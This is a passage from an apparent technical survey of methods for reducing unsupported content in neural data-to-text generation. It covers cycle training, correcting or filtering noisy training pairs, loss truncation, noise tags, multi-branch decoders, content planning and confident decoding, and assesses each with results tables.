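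More surprisingly, cycle training with 100 pairs also beat ordinary training on all the pairs, possibly because data extracted from a text match it better than the original data do. The evidence for this advantage is thin, however. Spread evenly over three methods and four datasets, 204 outputs come to only 17 per combination, so one or two bad texts can change a result considerably. Much of the difference in additions comes from one collection of Wikipedia tables, where the rates were 0 and 24.5 per 100 triples. On E2E, neither method added anything.

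The experts also did not count an addition as an error if the reference text contained it. This rule excludes the additions that generators tend to learn from noisy references, so the true rates of unsupported content may be higher. Cycle training has a much smaller advantage on automatic scores. On WebNLG, its PARENT score was 46.1, compared with 45.7 for ordinary training on all the pairs, and its BLEU score was slightly lower, at 41.8 compared with 42.8.

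The "unpaired" texts and data were also unusually well matched, because Wang and colleagues made them by shuffling paired datasets. The collection therefore still contained the right data for every text. To test how much this matters, they trained networks without any matched pairs, using half of WebNLG's data and varying how many of the texts came from the same pairs.

| Texts with matching data | PARENT | BLEU |
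|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.3 | 26.7 |
| 25% | 39.3 | 32.2 |
| 50% | 43.1 | 35.8 |
| 75% | 43.5 | 36.9 |
| 100% | 43.8 | 37.4 |

Most of the benefit appeared by 50% overlap, which Wang and colleagues consider realistic because related collections, such as Wikipedia articles and infoboxes, may overlap even more. But in their experiment, each text either had data that matched it well or had none. The experiment did not include partial matches, although a Wikipedia biography and its infobox usually each lack some facts the other contains.

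Content selection also remains difficult. In the datasets that Wang and colleagues used, a text is meant to express essentially all of its triples, so it is reasonable to expect the data to be recoverable from the text. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) applies cycle consistency to another structured source, formal verification certificates, to keep the explanations faithful to them. A text based on an infobox or a box score, however, should leave out most of the data. The text-to-data-to-text cycle could still work there, but the writing network would be trained only on facts that someone had already chosen to express, so it would learn to put those facts into words but not which facts to choose.

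## Removing, labelling or isolating unsupported words in training

Label prediction and reward-based training both keep the ordinary likelihood loss, so the generator is still trained to produce every unsupported word in the references. Some methods instead correct the source so that it supports those words, delete them from the text, or drop the pairs that contain them. Others keep every pair but mark the unsupported content, so that the generator learns to associate it with the mark and leaves it out when the mark is absent.

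### Correcting the source

When the attributes form a small fixed set, the source is easier to correct than the text. Dušek and colleagues corrected E2E's sources with a handwritten script. Nie, Yao and colleagues (2019) trained a network to do the same in *A Simple Recipe towards Reducing Hallucination in Neural Surface Realisation*. In one of their examples, the source gives the Golden Palace a rating of 5 out of 5 and a cheap price, but the text calls it "a restaurant specializing in breakfast in the low price range". Correcting the source would remove the rating and add that the place is a restaurant. The mention of breakfast would stay unsupported because none of E2E's fixed values covers it.

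The network reads a text $X$ and chooses a value, or "none", for each attribute. It turns each candidate $r$, such as "price: cheap", into a vector $\mathbf{c}_r$. It also uses attention to combine the most relevant words of the text into a vector $\mathbf{d}_r$. The closer the two vectors are, the more probable the candidate:

$$p(r\mid X)=\frac{\exp(-\lVert\mathbf{d}_r-\mathbf{c}_r\rVert^2)}{\sum_{r'}\exp(-\lVert\mathbf{d}_{r'}-\mathbf{c}_{r'}\rVert^2)}$$

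The sum runs over all values of the same attribute. The difficulty is that the network has to learn from the same noisy pairs that it should correct, so Nie and colleagues retrain it on its own most confident predictions:

1. They train the network on the original pairs for five epochs.
2. The network predicts the attributes of every training text.
3. They keep the 40% of texts with the most confident predictions, and remove from these any value whose probability is below the average for its attribute.
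4. They train on the result and go back to step 2, five times in all.
5. The final network predicts attributes for every text, and these replace the original source.

According to a handwritten matching script, the share of training pairs with an error fell from 35.5% to 16.3%. Without the repeated training it fell only to 25.1%. Nie and colleagues then trained a standard encoder-decoder on each version of the data, and three crowd workers judged its output for 100 test items:

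| Training data | Correct | Missing value | Added value | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.1% | 50.7% | 4.0% | 0.7% |
| Refined | 93.9% | 3.4% | 2.7% | 0% |

Almost all of the improvement came from fewer omissions, as with the handwritten cleaning of E2E. Additions fell by about one text in a hundred, which could easily be due to chance.

The method needs a list of every possible value. Nie and colleagues state that it also needs the noise to be no more than moderate, because otherwise even the network's confident predictions would be wrong. Some corrections also remove useful information. For a text that describes a pub with "average prices", the network changed the price in the source from "20-25" to "moderate". The pair then matches better, but a generator trained on it doesn't learn which numbers count as average.

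A cruder correction is possible for open-ended text. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Faithfulness in Open Domain Table-to-text Generation from an Entity-centric View*, used WikiPerson, a dataset of 250,186 training pairs of tables and Wikipedia biographies averaging 88 words. They trained BART to write each biography from a list of the names, places and dates that a program had found in it, rather than from its table, so every name and date in the training text had support. In testing, they gave BART the values from the table instead. Annotators marked 12.0% of the words in its output as hallucinated, compared with 20.9% after ordinary training, and it still covered 98% of the table. But its texts were much shorter (50 words instead of 82), and the program finds only names, dates and similar items, so unsupported claims in ordinary words remain in the training data.

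### Keeping only the cleanest pairs

A simpler remedy is to drop the noisy pairs. Filippova ranked the WikiBio pairs by how many of the text's words also occur in the table, and trained an encoder-decoder on the best fifth. This barely raised PARENT precision, to 76.3 from the 75.9 of the same network trained on all the pairs. Recall fell from 42.0 to 37.7 and BLEU from 41.0 to 31.9. A fifth of WikiBio is still more than 110,000 pairs, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't fully explain these drops. WikiBio's clean references tend to leave out much of the table, and a generator trained only on them learns to do the same.

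Liu and colleagues had much better results on WikiPerson. They ranked the pairs by the number of unsupported names and dates per word and trained BART on the cleanest 5%. They also tried cutting every reference after its first or second sentence, because unsupported content is more common towards the end of a biography.

| Training data | Unsupported names and dates per 100 words | Table entries covered | Words per text |
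|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 9.9 | 98.3% | 81.6 |
| Random 5% of pairs | 9.4 | 98.4% | 61.7 |
| Cleanest 5% of pairs | 1.8 | 98.9% | 46.7 |
| All pairs, first two sentences | 6.7 | 89.6% | 40.9 |
| All pairs, first sentence | 4.3 | 75.4% | 25.5 |

Selecting clean pairs removed most of the unsupported names and dates without reducing coverage, whereas cutting the references removed fewer and greatly reduced coverage. The same program chose the pairs and counted the errors, so the count somewhat overstates the benefit of selection. But the PARENT score, which does not depend on that program, also rose, from 52.5 to 59.3.

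Selection probably worked on WikiPerson and not on WikiBio for two reasons. First, WikiPerson's references express 99% of their table entries, so a clean reference is usually also complete. Second, BART was already pretrained on English text. Training it on a random 5% of the pairs gave the same coverage as training it on the full dataset, so shrinking the training set did little harm.

*uFACT* (Anders, Coca and Byrne, 2022) also found that a pretrained network gains from filtering. T5 scored 43.6 on PARENT when trained on a faithful fifth of WebNLG, compared with 33.3 when trained on the whole dataset. This result is hard to trust, partly because people wrote WebNLG's texts from the facts, which leaves little noise to remove. The unfiltered version also reached a BLEU score of only 18.9, while the paper lists 61.4 for a larger T5 model from earlier work.

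Their other experiments added pairs from a dataset built from Wikipedia infoboxes. Unfiltered pairs raised the score of the model trained on filtered WebNLG data to 46.5, slightly more than filtered ones did (45.3). Clean pairs from the target dataset seem to matter most, and other data can help even when it is noisy. *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (2025) applies data filtering to instruction tuning, where training on texts that contain knowledge unfamiliar to the model can encourage hallucination.

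### Deleting the unsupported words

Filtering out whole pairs also discards their supported words. Rebuffel and colleagues tested deleting only the words in WikiBio references that their co-occurrence labels marked as unsupported, then training a standard network on what was left. People judged 86.1% of the network's texts factual, the highest share for any system in the study. But the texts expressed only 4.07 table entries on average, compared with 4.47 for the references, and fewer of them were fluent. For Wayne Dynes, whose infobox lists three occupations, the network generated only "wayne r. dynes is a professor".

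Deletion changes what the generator learns about where a sentence ends. In the earlier invented example, 300 of 1,000 references stopped after the occupation and 700 continued with an unsupported detail. After deletion, all 1,000 stop there. About a fifth of the words labelled unsupported are in fact supported, so deletion also removes supported facts from the references. Filippova avoided deletion because it easily produces ungrammatical training text. ToTTo's annotators repaired the grammar after deleting words, but nobody does so here.

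### Dropping examples with a high loss

Loss truncation needs no labels. In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) reason that a reference with invented facts should be hard to predict. They checked 300 news headlines from the Gigaword summarization dataset against their articles and found that 35% contained new facts. For example, one headline gives Thursday as the day of a software release, but the article does not mention Thursday. The average loss was 34.3 for headlines with new facts and 20.5 for the rest.

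The network first trains on every example, because losses mean little at the start and it learns to write fluently even from the noisy texts. After that, a program tracks the losses of the last 10,000 examples, and training ignores any example whose loss is among the highest fraction $c$ of these.

Kang and Hashimoto also give a theoretical reason. The log loss has no upper limit, so a few references that the network considers nearly impossible can dominate training. They would prefer to minimize the total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}$, which measures how well the best possible classifier could tell generated texts from human ones. It is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 1 if it is always right. This distance is hard to minimize directly, but they prove that

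$$\mathrm{TV}^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\Vert\,\hat{p}) + 2c + c^2$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the network's distribution, $p_t$ is the distribution of references after dropping a fraction $c$, and $\mathrm{KL}$ is the part of the log loss on the remaining references that better training could remove. Suppose a network fits 90% of the references perfectly and cannot produce the other 10%. The true distance is 0.1. The ordinary log loss is infinite, but with $c = 0.1$ the formula bounds the distance at 0.46. For large $c$ the bound is uninformative, because the distance can never exceed 1. In the main experiment $c$ was 0.6, which makes the right-hand side at least 1.56.

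In that experiment, crowd workers rated how much of each headline's information was in the article. Loss truncation scored 3.79, ordinary training with beam search 3.51, and the human headlines 3.63. The truncated network also had the advantage of selection, because the researchers sampled many headlines from it and chose among the 10% with the lowest loss. Their only test on structured data used E2E, where BLEU rose from 0.64 to 0.72. They did not measure unsupported content in that test.

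Loss truncation assumes that unsupported words have a high loss, which is false for common additions. In the missing-nationality example, a network trained on the noisy references gives "american" a probability of 0.4, so the word adds only 0.9 to the loss. A rare but supported occupation with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Loss truncation would therefore drop the pair with the rare occupation before the one with the unsupported nationality.

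Evidence from summarization supports this objection. Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, describe a medical dataset whose reference summaries often say "The evidence is current to" a date that the source lacks. Fine-tuned models learned the phrase and filled in wrong dates. Across five datasets, references with unsupported names, dates or numbers had only slightly higher losses than other references after one epoch. On XSum, a dataset of BBC news summaries, the unsupported items were easier to predict than the supported ones, with average losses of 0.95 and 1.35.

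Loss truncation therefore worked well on some datasets and hardly at all on others. It cut the share of outputs with an unsupported item from 69.3% to 42.7% on the medical summaries, but only from 76.9% to 72.6% on XSum. Flores and Cohan also tried choosing which examples to drop using only the loss on names, dates and numbers. This cut the share on the medical summaries further, to 20.6%, but the outputs also overlapped much less with the references, and XSum did not improve.

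Loss truncation reduced faithfulness when Hari, Gupta and Varma (2024) tested it on noisy structured data. In *Curriculum Learning for Cross-Lingual Data-to-Text Generation With Noisy Data*, they trained a small multilingual network to write sentences in English and up to 11 Indian languages from English facts. One of their two datasets, XAlign, pairs Wikidata facts with Wikipedia sentences automatically, so some references contain unsupported details. One calls a cricketer Thai when the facts give only her birth date and occupation. The average faithfulness score, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 0.43 with ordinary training to 0.38 with loss truncation on XAlign, and from 0.34 to 0.18 on a translated version of ToTTo.

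Hari and colleagues had more success when they measured noise directly. They trained a classifier on a small set of human labels (GPT-4 labels for the translated ToTTo) to estimate how completely each pair matches. Training the generator starts with all pairs and drops the worst-matched groups one phase at a time, so it ends on the cleanest pairs. Averaged over English, Hindi and Telugu, human ratings of faithfulness rose from 0.53 to 0.67 on XAlign and from 0.44 to 0.50 on the translated ToTTo. Coverage rose slightly in all six comparisons. Gradual filtering can therefore avoid the loss of coverage that Filippova found when training on only the cleanest fifth of the data, although Hari and colleagues also used a different, pretrained network, which may explain some of the difference.

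### Labelling each pair with its noise level

Filippova's own method keeps all the pairs and gives the generator a label for how noisy each one is. She tested two ways of scoring the noise. The word-overlap score is the share of the words in the text $y$ that do not occur in the source $x$. If $W_y$ and $W_x$ are the two sets of words, it is

$$hal_{WO} = 1-\frac{|W_y\cap W_x|}{|W_y|}$$

The other is her comparison of a network that sees the table ($LM_x$) with one that sees only the text so far ($LM$). In symbols, that score is

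$$hal_{LM} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathbb{1}\big[\tilde{y}_t\neq y_t \;\text{ and }\; p_{LM}(y_t)>p_{LM_x}(y_t)\big]$$

Here $\tilde{y}_t$ is the word that $LM_x$ considers most likely at position $t$.

The table below works through her "french writer" example with an invented name and invented probabilities.

| Word | In the table? | Prediction of $LM_x$ | Probability from $LM_x$ | Probability from $LM$ |
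|---|---|---|---|---|
| anne | Yes | anne | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| martin | Yes | martin | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| is | No | is | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| a | No | a | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| french | No | writer | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| writer | Yes | writer | 0.70 | 0.05 |

Word overlap counts "is", "a" and "french" as noise, which gives a score of 3/6, or 0.50. The comparison of networks leaves out "is" and "a", which need no support, and counts only "french", for a score of 1/6, or 0.17.

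Filippova sorts the pairs by score into five groups and adds the group's tag to the front of each source. The network learns a vector for each tag, just as it does for words. When it generates text for a new table, it always receives the tag for the cleanest group.

The tag changes which probabilities best fit the data. Without it, "american" is the most probable choice in the invented nationality example, so the generator writes it. Suppose the cleanest 200 references include 150 with no nationality, 30 with "american" and 20 with another nationality. Given the cleanest tag, omitting the nationality has a probability of 0.75, so the generator omits it even if the score has misjudged a quarter of the group. The network still learns names, occupations and sentence structure from the other 800 references.

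The advantage over filtering shows up clearly in PARENT, because Filippova used word overlap for both. Training on the cleanest fifth alone gave a precision of 76.3 and a recall of 37.7. Training on everything with tags gave 79.5 and 40.9. She then had people rate the output for 200 test tables, with three ratings for each text:

| Generator | Faithful | Faithful or mostly faithful | Fluent | Table cells expressed |
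|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 51% | 67% | 90% | 4.5 |
| Tagged by word overlap | 76% | 82% | 93% | 4.3 |
| Tagged by comparing networks | 66% | 80% | 96% | 4.5 |

Both tags made the output much more faithful. The plain generator has the same architecture and training pairs, so the improvement must come from the tags. The tag based on comparing networks kept the plain generator's coverage, while the one based on word overlap reduced it slightly.

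In this table, the network comparison did better on fluency and coverage, but word overlap was ahead by ten points on faithfulness, possibly because it counts an unsupported "american" every time, while the network comparison misses such common additions. Filippova's discussion nevertheless describes the network comparison as the better method in the human evaluation, presumably because it allows for paraphrase and inference.

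### Giving unsupported words their own branch

Filippova's method tags each text as a whole, although most noisy texts are partly right. The sentence about the cyclist Kian Emadi adds a birth date and a nationality, but "track cyclist" is supported. The whole sentence is still tagged as noisy, so the generator learns less about how to write a clean one. Rebuffel and colleagues therefore apply the control to individual words instead of whole texts.

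Their generator has one encoder and three decoders, or branches, which they call content, hallucination and fluency. Each branch is a recurrent network that reads the previous word and the attention-weighted source. A weighted sum of their three vectors determines the next word:

$$\mathbf{d}_t=\omega_t^{c}\,\mathbf{d}_t^{c}+\omega_t^{h}\,\mathbf{d}_t^{h}+\omega_t^{f}\,\mathbf{d}_t^{f}$$

During training, the weights depend on the alignment label of the word the network must predict. For example, in "Giuseppe Mariani was an Italian art director", the table does not support "Italian".

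| Situation | Content | Hallucination | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a supported word, such as "director" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Training on an unsupported word, such as "Italian" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Generating a new text | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The content branch has a weight of 0 at "Italian", so training does not adjust it to predict that word. It still receives "Italian" as the previous word at the next step, so it learns to continue with "art director". If the labels are accurate, the content branch is never active when the next word is an unsupported nationality, so a generator that relies on this branch should give such words a low probability, however common they are in the references.

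The separation is incomplete, because the fluency branch and the final layer train on every word. The labels are also imperfect. The three-branch generator still called Dynes "american", as the plain one did.

Anyone using the generator can change the weights without retraining it. Rebuffel and colleagues report these results on WikiBio:

| Content, hallucination, fluency | BLEU | PARENT precision | PARENT recall |
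|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 38.9 | 80.4 | 45.0 |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 | 41.6 | 79.0 | 46.4 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 42.7 | 73.0 | 45.8 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 22.6 | 53.9 | 33.0 |

Switching off the hallucination branch gives the highest precision of the four settings, but a weight of 0.1 makes the texts more complete and closer to the references. Above 0.2, the output breaks down because that branch has learned to produce only fragments. BLEU is highest at 0.2, where precision has already dropped by six points, so tuning by BLEU would have led to a less faithful setting.

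#### Results on WikiBio

Sixteen annotators rated texts for 300 tables. The strong rival in the results below is an earlier network that reads each table in two stages and trains on three extra tasks. It had the best BLEU score in the study (45.1). The "unsupported words" column comes from the automatic labels.

| Text | Factual | Fluent or mostly fluent | Table entries expressed | Unsupported words |
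|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia reference | 32.0% | 98.7% | 4.47 | 23.8% |
| Plain generator | – | – | – | 4.2% |
| Strong rival | 55.0% | 97.4% | 4.45 | 10.1% |
| Trained after deleting words | 86.1% | 93.5% | 4.07 | 0.7% |
| Three branches | 76.6% | 99.6% | 4.46 | 1.4% |

The three-branch generator expressed as much of the table as the rival and the references, and was factual far more often. Deleting words gave more factual texts, but they expressed about 0.4 fewer table entries per text. The better choice depends on whether a missing fact or a false one does more harm.

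It is less certain how much the branches themselves contribute, because the annotators did not rate the plain generator. Comparison with the rival favours the branches, since the rival's output has more than twice as many unsupported words as the plain generator's, according to the automatic labels. The plain generator would probably have scored above 55% too.

The 4.2% and 1.4% figures are comparable, but both were measured with the same labels that guided the training. Precision on PARENT did not improve. It was 79.8 for the plain generator and 79.0 with three branches, while recall rose from 45.0 to 46.4. The generator with three branches may still have improved, because leaving out an unsupported word does not raise the PARENT score if that word is also in the reference.

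These figures also cannot be compared with Filippova's, even though her best result, 76%, looks almost identical. Her raters accepted background knowledge that a non-expert would have, the test tables differed, and Rebuffel and colleagues' plain network was already stronger than hers, with a PARENT recall of 45.0 compared with 42.0.

#### A test with noisier references

Rebuffel and colleagues ran a direct comparison on ToTTo, pairing the highlighted source cells with the original Wikipedia sentences from before annotators edited them. This time, people also rated the plain generator and one that used tags based on word overlap.

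| Text | Factual | Factual or mostly factual | Fluent or mostly fluent | Cells expressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited reference | 79.4% | 91.2% | 97.1% | 3.62 |
| Plain generator | 20.6% | 53.0% | 55.9% | 2.82 |
| Trained after deleting words | 50.0% | 70.6% | 29.4% | 2.71 |
| Tagged by word overlap | 32.4% | 61.8% | 61.7% | 2.73 |
| Three branches | 55.9% | 85.3% | 91.2% | 3.61 |

Human raters scored the three-branch generator best on every measure, by an especially large margin in fluency. Deleting words from such noisy sentences left mostly fragments, and the network trained on them wrote only "range from 1.25 to 37" when given the output voltage of an electronic component. The tagged generator tended to copy cells without forming a sentence, and wrote "Output voltage range 1.25 - 37 - 37." Rebuffel and colleagues think too few training sentences were clean enough for it to learn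 what the cleanest tag means. The copying raised its PARENT precision to 77.6, compared with 50.4 for three branches, the reverse of the human ranking.

People appear to have rated only about 34 texts per system, since all the percentages are close to multiples of 1/34. If so, the lead over deletion in fully factual texts is just two texts, while the lead over the plain generator is about 12 texts and unlikely to be chance. The raters also seem to have been lenient, as they judged 79.4% of the unedited references factual, although ToTTo's annotators had found something to delete in 85% of such sentences.

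## Choosing facts before writing and tracking them during it

The methods described so far change what a generator learns from divergent references. Other methods mostly leave the references alone and directly control which facts go into the text. Some choose the facts before writing starts, so the generator only has to put them into words. Others check words or candidate texts against the source during generation.

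### Planning a basketball report

A RotoWire report expresses only a few dozen of the hundreds of records in its box score. Puduppully, Dong and Lapata (2018), in *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning*, divide the work between two networks. One picks and orders records, and the other writes a report from those records alone. With $r$ for the box score, $z$ for the plan and $y$ for the text, the model is

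$$p(y\mid r)=\sum_z p(z\mid r)\,p(y\mid r,z)$$

It works in three steps:

1. Each record becomes a vector $\mathbf{r}_j$, and attention over all the other records gives a weighted sum $\mathbf{c}_j$ of them. A gate $\mathbf{g}_j=\sigma(\mathbf{W}_g[\mathbf{r}_j;\mathbf{c}_j])$ then multiplies each component of $\mathbf{r}_j$ by a number between 0 and 1. A player's rebounds are more likely to be worth reporting if he also scored a lot, and the gate can learn such connections.
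2. A recurrent network builds the plan by pointing to one record at a time. If $\mathbf{h}_k$ summarizes the plan so far, the probability of picking record $j$ next is proportional to $\exp(\mathbf{h}_k^{\top}\mathbf{W}_c(\mathbf{g}_j\odot\mathbf{r}_j))$, where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors component by component.
3. An encoder-decoder with attention and copying turns the plan into text. Its attention covers only the planned records.

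For a Boston win over Indiana, the plan lists both teams' names and scores, then Indiana's shooting percentages, Boston's season record, and the figures for Boston players Isaiah Thomas and Kelly Olynyk.

RotoWire contains no plans to learn from, so Puduppully and colleagues made them from the reference texts. They retrained Wiseman and colleagues' fact extractor and ran it on these texts. The records extracted from each text, in order of mention, form its plan. The extractor was 94% accurate and found about 80% of the relations that the box score supports.

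Training maximizes $\log p(z\mid r)+\log p(y\mid r,z)$ for this one extracted plan, because summing over all possible plans would take far too long. The missing 20% affects this training because when the extractor overlooks a player's rebounds, the writing network still has to produce them from a plan that lacks them. The references also still mention winning streaks and injuries, so they diverge from the plans even more than from the full box score.

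The results below are for development data. "Correct" is the share of extracted records that match the box score. Selection precision and recall compare the extracted records with those in the journalist's report.

| Generator | Correct | Records per text | Selection precision | Selection recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 75.1% | 21.9 | 28.0% | 32.7% |
| Gate only | 80.6% | 24.9 | 28.6% | 35.2% |
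| Plan only | 84.9% | 33.7 | 29.6% | 44.7% |
| Gate and plan | 87.5% | 33.9 | 33.5% | 51.2% |
| Templates | 99.9% | 54.3 | 26.6% | 59.2% |

The full system states about 12 more records per text than the version without a plan, and a larger share of them is correct. Its selection precision is only 33.5%, but a record that one journalist left out isn't necessarily a bad choice, since reporters also differ in which facts they choose.

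Human judgments for 30 games support the gain in accuracy. Crowd workers found 4.90 supported and 0.90 contradicted facts per sentence, compared with 3.19 and 1.09 for Wiseman and colleagues' best system. The share of checked facts that were contradicted fell from about 25% to 16%, mostly because each sentence contained more supported facts. The number of contradictions per sentence hardly changed.

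Later planners work with larger units. *Data-to-text Generation with Macro Planning* (2021) plans whole paragraphs, each about a player, a team or an event, and its RotoWire output contained fewer contradictions than that of an encoder-decoder without a plan. *Data-to-text Generation with Variational Sequential Planning* (2022) alternates between planning a paragraph and writing it, so each new plan can depend on the text so far. When a text should cover the whole source, a plan only has to determine order and structure. *Improving Quality and Efficiency in Plan-based Neural Data-to-Text Generation* (2019) uses plans this way to reduce omissions and unsupported content.

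### Selection as a separate setting

A plan extracted from a reference is only one of many reasonable plans. In *Select and Attend*, Shen, Suzuki and colleagues (2019) treat selection as a hidden variable, which the system learns without using extracted plans as targets. Each source word $i$ has a mask $\beta_i$, which is 1 if the word is selected and 0 otherwise. A small network predicts the probability $\gamma_i$ that $\beta_i$ is 1. The decoder starts from an average of the selected words' vectors and gives every unselected word an attention weight of zero.

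A user can change the text by editing the mask by hand. In an example from news headlines, selecting "sri lankan", "closure" and "schools" gives "sri lanka closes schools". Also selecting "Wednesday" adds "on Wednesday" to the headline.

The difficulty is that nobody knows the right mask for a training pair, and trying all $2^n$ masks for $n$ source words is impossible. Shen and colleagues therefore train a helper network $q$ that also reads the reference text, so it can infer which source words the writer used. Training maximizes

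$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta\sim q}\big[\log p(Y\mid X,\beta)\big]-\lambda\,\big|\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,\gamma)-\epsilon\big|$$

The first term rewards masks that make the reference text probable. The $\mathrm{KL}$ term measures how much the helper's masks differ from those predicted from the source alone. Without the second term, selecting every word would be safest, because hiding a needed word makes the reference text less probable. The $\mathrm{KL}$ would then be 0, and the mask would have no effect. A larger $\epsilon$ prevents this by requiring the mask to carry information about the text.

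With $\epsilon$ set to 0.15 per source word, the system selected 34% of the source words on WikiBio and scored 44.5 BLEU, compared with 44.8 for an ordinary encoder-decoder with access to every word. When the selector and generator were trained separately, with the selector learning to pick words that also occur in the reference, BLEU fell to 9.5. On news headlines, people judged 74% of the jointly trained system's texts fluent, compared with 83% of the ordinary encoder-decoder's.

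These experiments measure control over content, but not faithfulness. The control is also incomplete because the encoder reads the whole source before the mask is applied, so the vector for a selected word can contain information from unselected words nearby.

### What happens when the right facts are supplied

Choosing facts narrows the input, but the writing network still learns its wording from the original references. Puduppully and colleagues print a report that their system generated on Golden State's win over Boston. It includes the claim that the Warriors had won "five of their last six games" and ends with Boston's next opponent. A plan consists only of pointers to box score records, and the box score has no records of streaks or schedules, so the writing network must have learned to add such statements from the journalists' reports. The system also attributes Boston's 6–6 record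 to the Warriors, which is an error of wording rather than selection.

Extraction-based scores mostly miss additions of this kind. The templates always end with a sentence about the teams' next games, which Wang removed from a later version because the data did not support it. Even so, 99.9% of the records extracted from the templates' text were correct.

Puduppully and colleagues also measured how closely the generated text followed its plan. Over 93% of the planned records appeared in the text, and a little over 85% of the records in the text were in the plan. The writing network therefore added as many as one in seven of the records in the text, although some of these may be extraction errors.

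They then replaced the learned plan with the one extracted from the journalist's own report. Selection precision rose from 33.5% to 88.5%, but the share of correct records rose only from 87.5% to 89.2%. Better selection evidently corrects few of the remaining false statements. It is less clear how many of these are really false, because the extractor also makes errors on correct sentences.

Wang's purified reports provide the opposite test, in which the writing improves while selection stays about the same. Training the planning system on them raised the share of correct records by four points, while selection precision went from 34.2% to 34.0% and recall from 51.2% to 49.1%. The gain must therefore come mainly from cleaner wording, though purification also changed the training plans, so the test doesn't fully separate the effects of wording and selection.

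Liu and colleagues tested plans on the WikiPerson biographies. Their planner lists the table's attributes in order, with markers between sentences, and BART writes the biography from this list. They trained BART in two ways. In ordinary plan training, the plan contains only facts from the table, but the reference text also includes names and dates that the table doesn't support. In augmented training, they add these names and dates to the plan, so BART never has to invent them. After training, both versions receive plans made only of table facts.

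| Training | Plan used for testing | Unsupported names and dates per 100 words | Words per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | None | 9.9 | 81.6 |
| Ordinary plan | From the reference | 9.7 | 81.6 |
| Ordinary plan | Learned | 5.3 | 53.2 |
| Augmented plan | From the reference | 2.9 | 60.6 |
| Augmented plan | Learned | 0.6 | 39.7 |

Giving an ordinarily trained writer the reference's own plan barely changed the rate of unsupported facts (9.7 compared with 9.9). With the same plans, augmented training cut the rate from 9.7 to 2.9. This is strong evidence that the writer's training matters more than the choice of facts.

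Oddly, learned plans led to fewer additions than plans taken from the references, probably because some reference sentences express nothing in the table and leave an empty place in the plan. BART then has to write a sentence without any facts for it. Liu and colleagues removed empty places and repeated facts from the learned plans but not from the reference plans, so the reference plans are not quite a test of perfect selection. WikiPerson's references also express nearly every table entry, so its plans mostly order facts instead of choosing them.

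Human annotators confirmed the ranking for learned plans. They marked 20.9% of words as hallucinated in texts generated without a plan, 15.3% in those with ordinary plans and 8.1% in those with augmented plans. The texts got much shorter but still covered almost the whole table, so most of what was lost was unsupported.

For example, the table for the politician Tom J. Murray lists him as a delegate to the Democratic National Convention but gives no year. Without a plan, BART wrote that he was a delegate "in 1968 and 1969", and with an ordinary plan it still wrote "in 1968". Augmented training removed the year. But in the same text, BART wrote that Murray graduated from the "law department" of Union University, while the table lists only the university. Augmented training covers names and dates, so BART can still learn to add details like this one.

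Leaving too much out of the input can also cause errors. ToTTo's generators receive only the highlighted cells, and *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems* (2024) describes a generator that invented a candidate's percentage of the vote. When the researchers added her actual percentage and her party to the input, the invented figure disappeared. Chen and colleagues likewise attribute some of their planner's remaining errors to missing background knowledge and suggest adding previous results and future games to the input. A selection component should therefore keep any fact the generator is likely to mention, even if it isn't the main topic.

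### Scoring how far each word rests on the source

*Sticking to the Facts* leaves the choice of facts to the generator but scores its confidence in each word, a method called confident decoding. The score builds on the changed attention formula, which allows the generator to ignore the source. The decoder's own vector $\mathbf{h}_t$ contains only the previous words, so the source can influence the next word only through the context vector $\mathbf{c}_t$. The attention score measures the size of that influence:

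$$A_t=\frac{\lVert\mathbf{c}_t\rVert}{\tfrac12\big(\lVert\mathbf{c}_t\rVert+\lVert\mathbf{h}_t\rVert+\lVert\mathbf{c}_t+\mathbf{h}_t\rVert\big)}$$

It ranges from 0 to 1. For a generator that can copy, the copying probability raises the score further. Since connecting words such as "born" also score low, a second language model, without access to the source, estimates how predictable each word is from the sentence pattern. If $P_B$ is its probability for the word, the confidence is

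$$C_t=A_t+(1-A_t)\,P_B(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1})$$

The second model should learn patterns rather than facts about particular people, so when the previous word came from the source, the method largely replaces it with a neutral symbol in this model's input.

During training, a program samples a shortened version of each reference, and the generator learns only from the words that remain. The chance of keeping a word is $C_t^{\rho}/(C_t^{\rho}+\gamma)$, with $\rho$ and $\gamma$ also learned in training. On WikiBio, $\rho$ reached about 3.4. The table uses invented scores and a $\gamma$ of 0.1.

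| Word | Attention score | Pattern probability | Confidence | Chance of keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| born | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| drummer (in the table) | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| attorney (not in the table) | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| american (not in the table) | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Training mostly drops "attorney" but keeps "american", which appears in so many biographies that it looks like part of the sentence pattern. This method, too, therefore has trouble with common additions.

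During writing, the method also multiplies a word's probability at each step by $C_t^{\kappa}$, with $\kappa$ at about 0.65 on WikiBio, and rescales the results to sum to 1. One version replaces any word whose confidence is below a threshold with a silent placeholder, which lets the decoder continue the sentence. The program deletes the placeholder afterwards.

Human raters judged 500 WikiBio texts from each system:

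| Generator | Faithful | Table cells covered | Fluent | Words per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying network | 79.6% | 39.4% | 93.6% | 19.1 |
| The same, with confident decoding | 86.8% | 37.8% | 94.6% | 17.0 |
| Transformer encoder | 75.6% | 38.4% | 95.2% | 20.1 |
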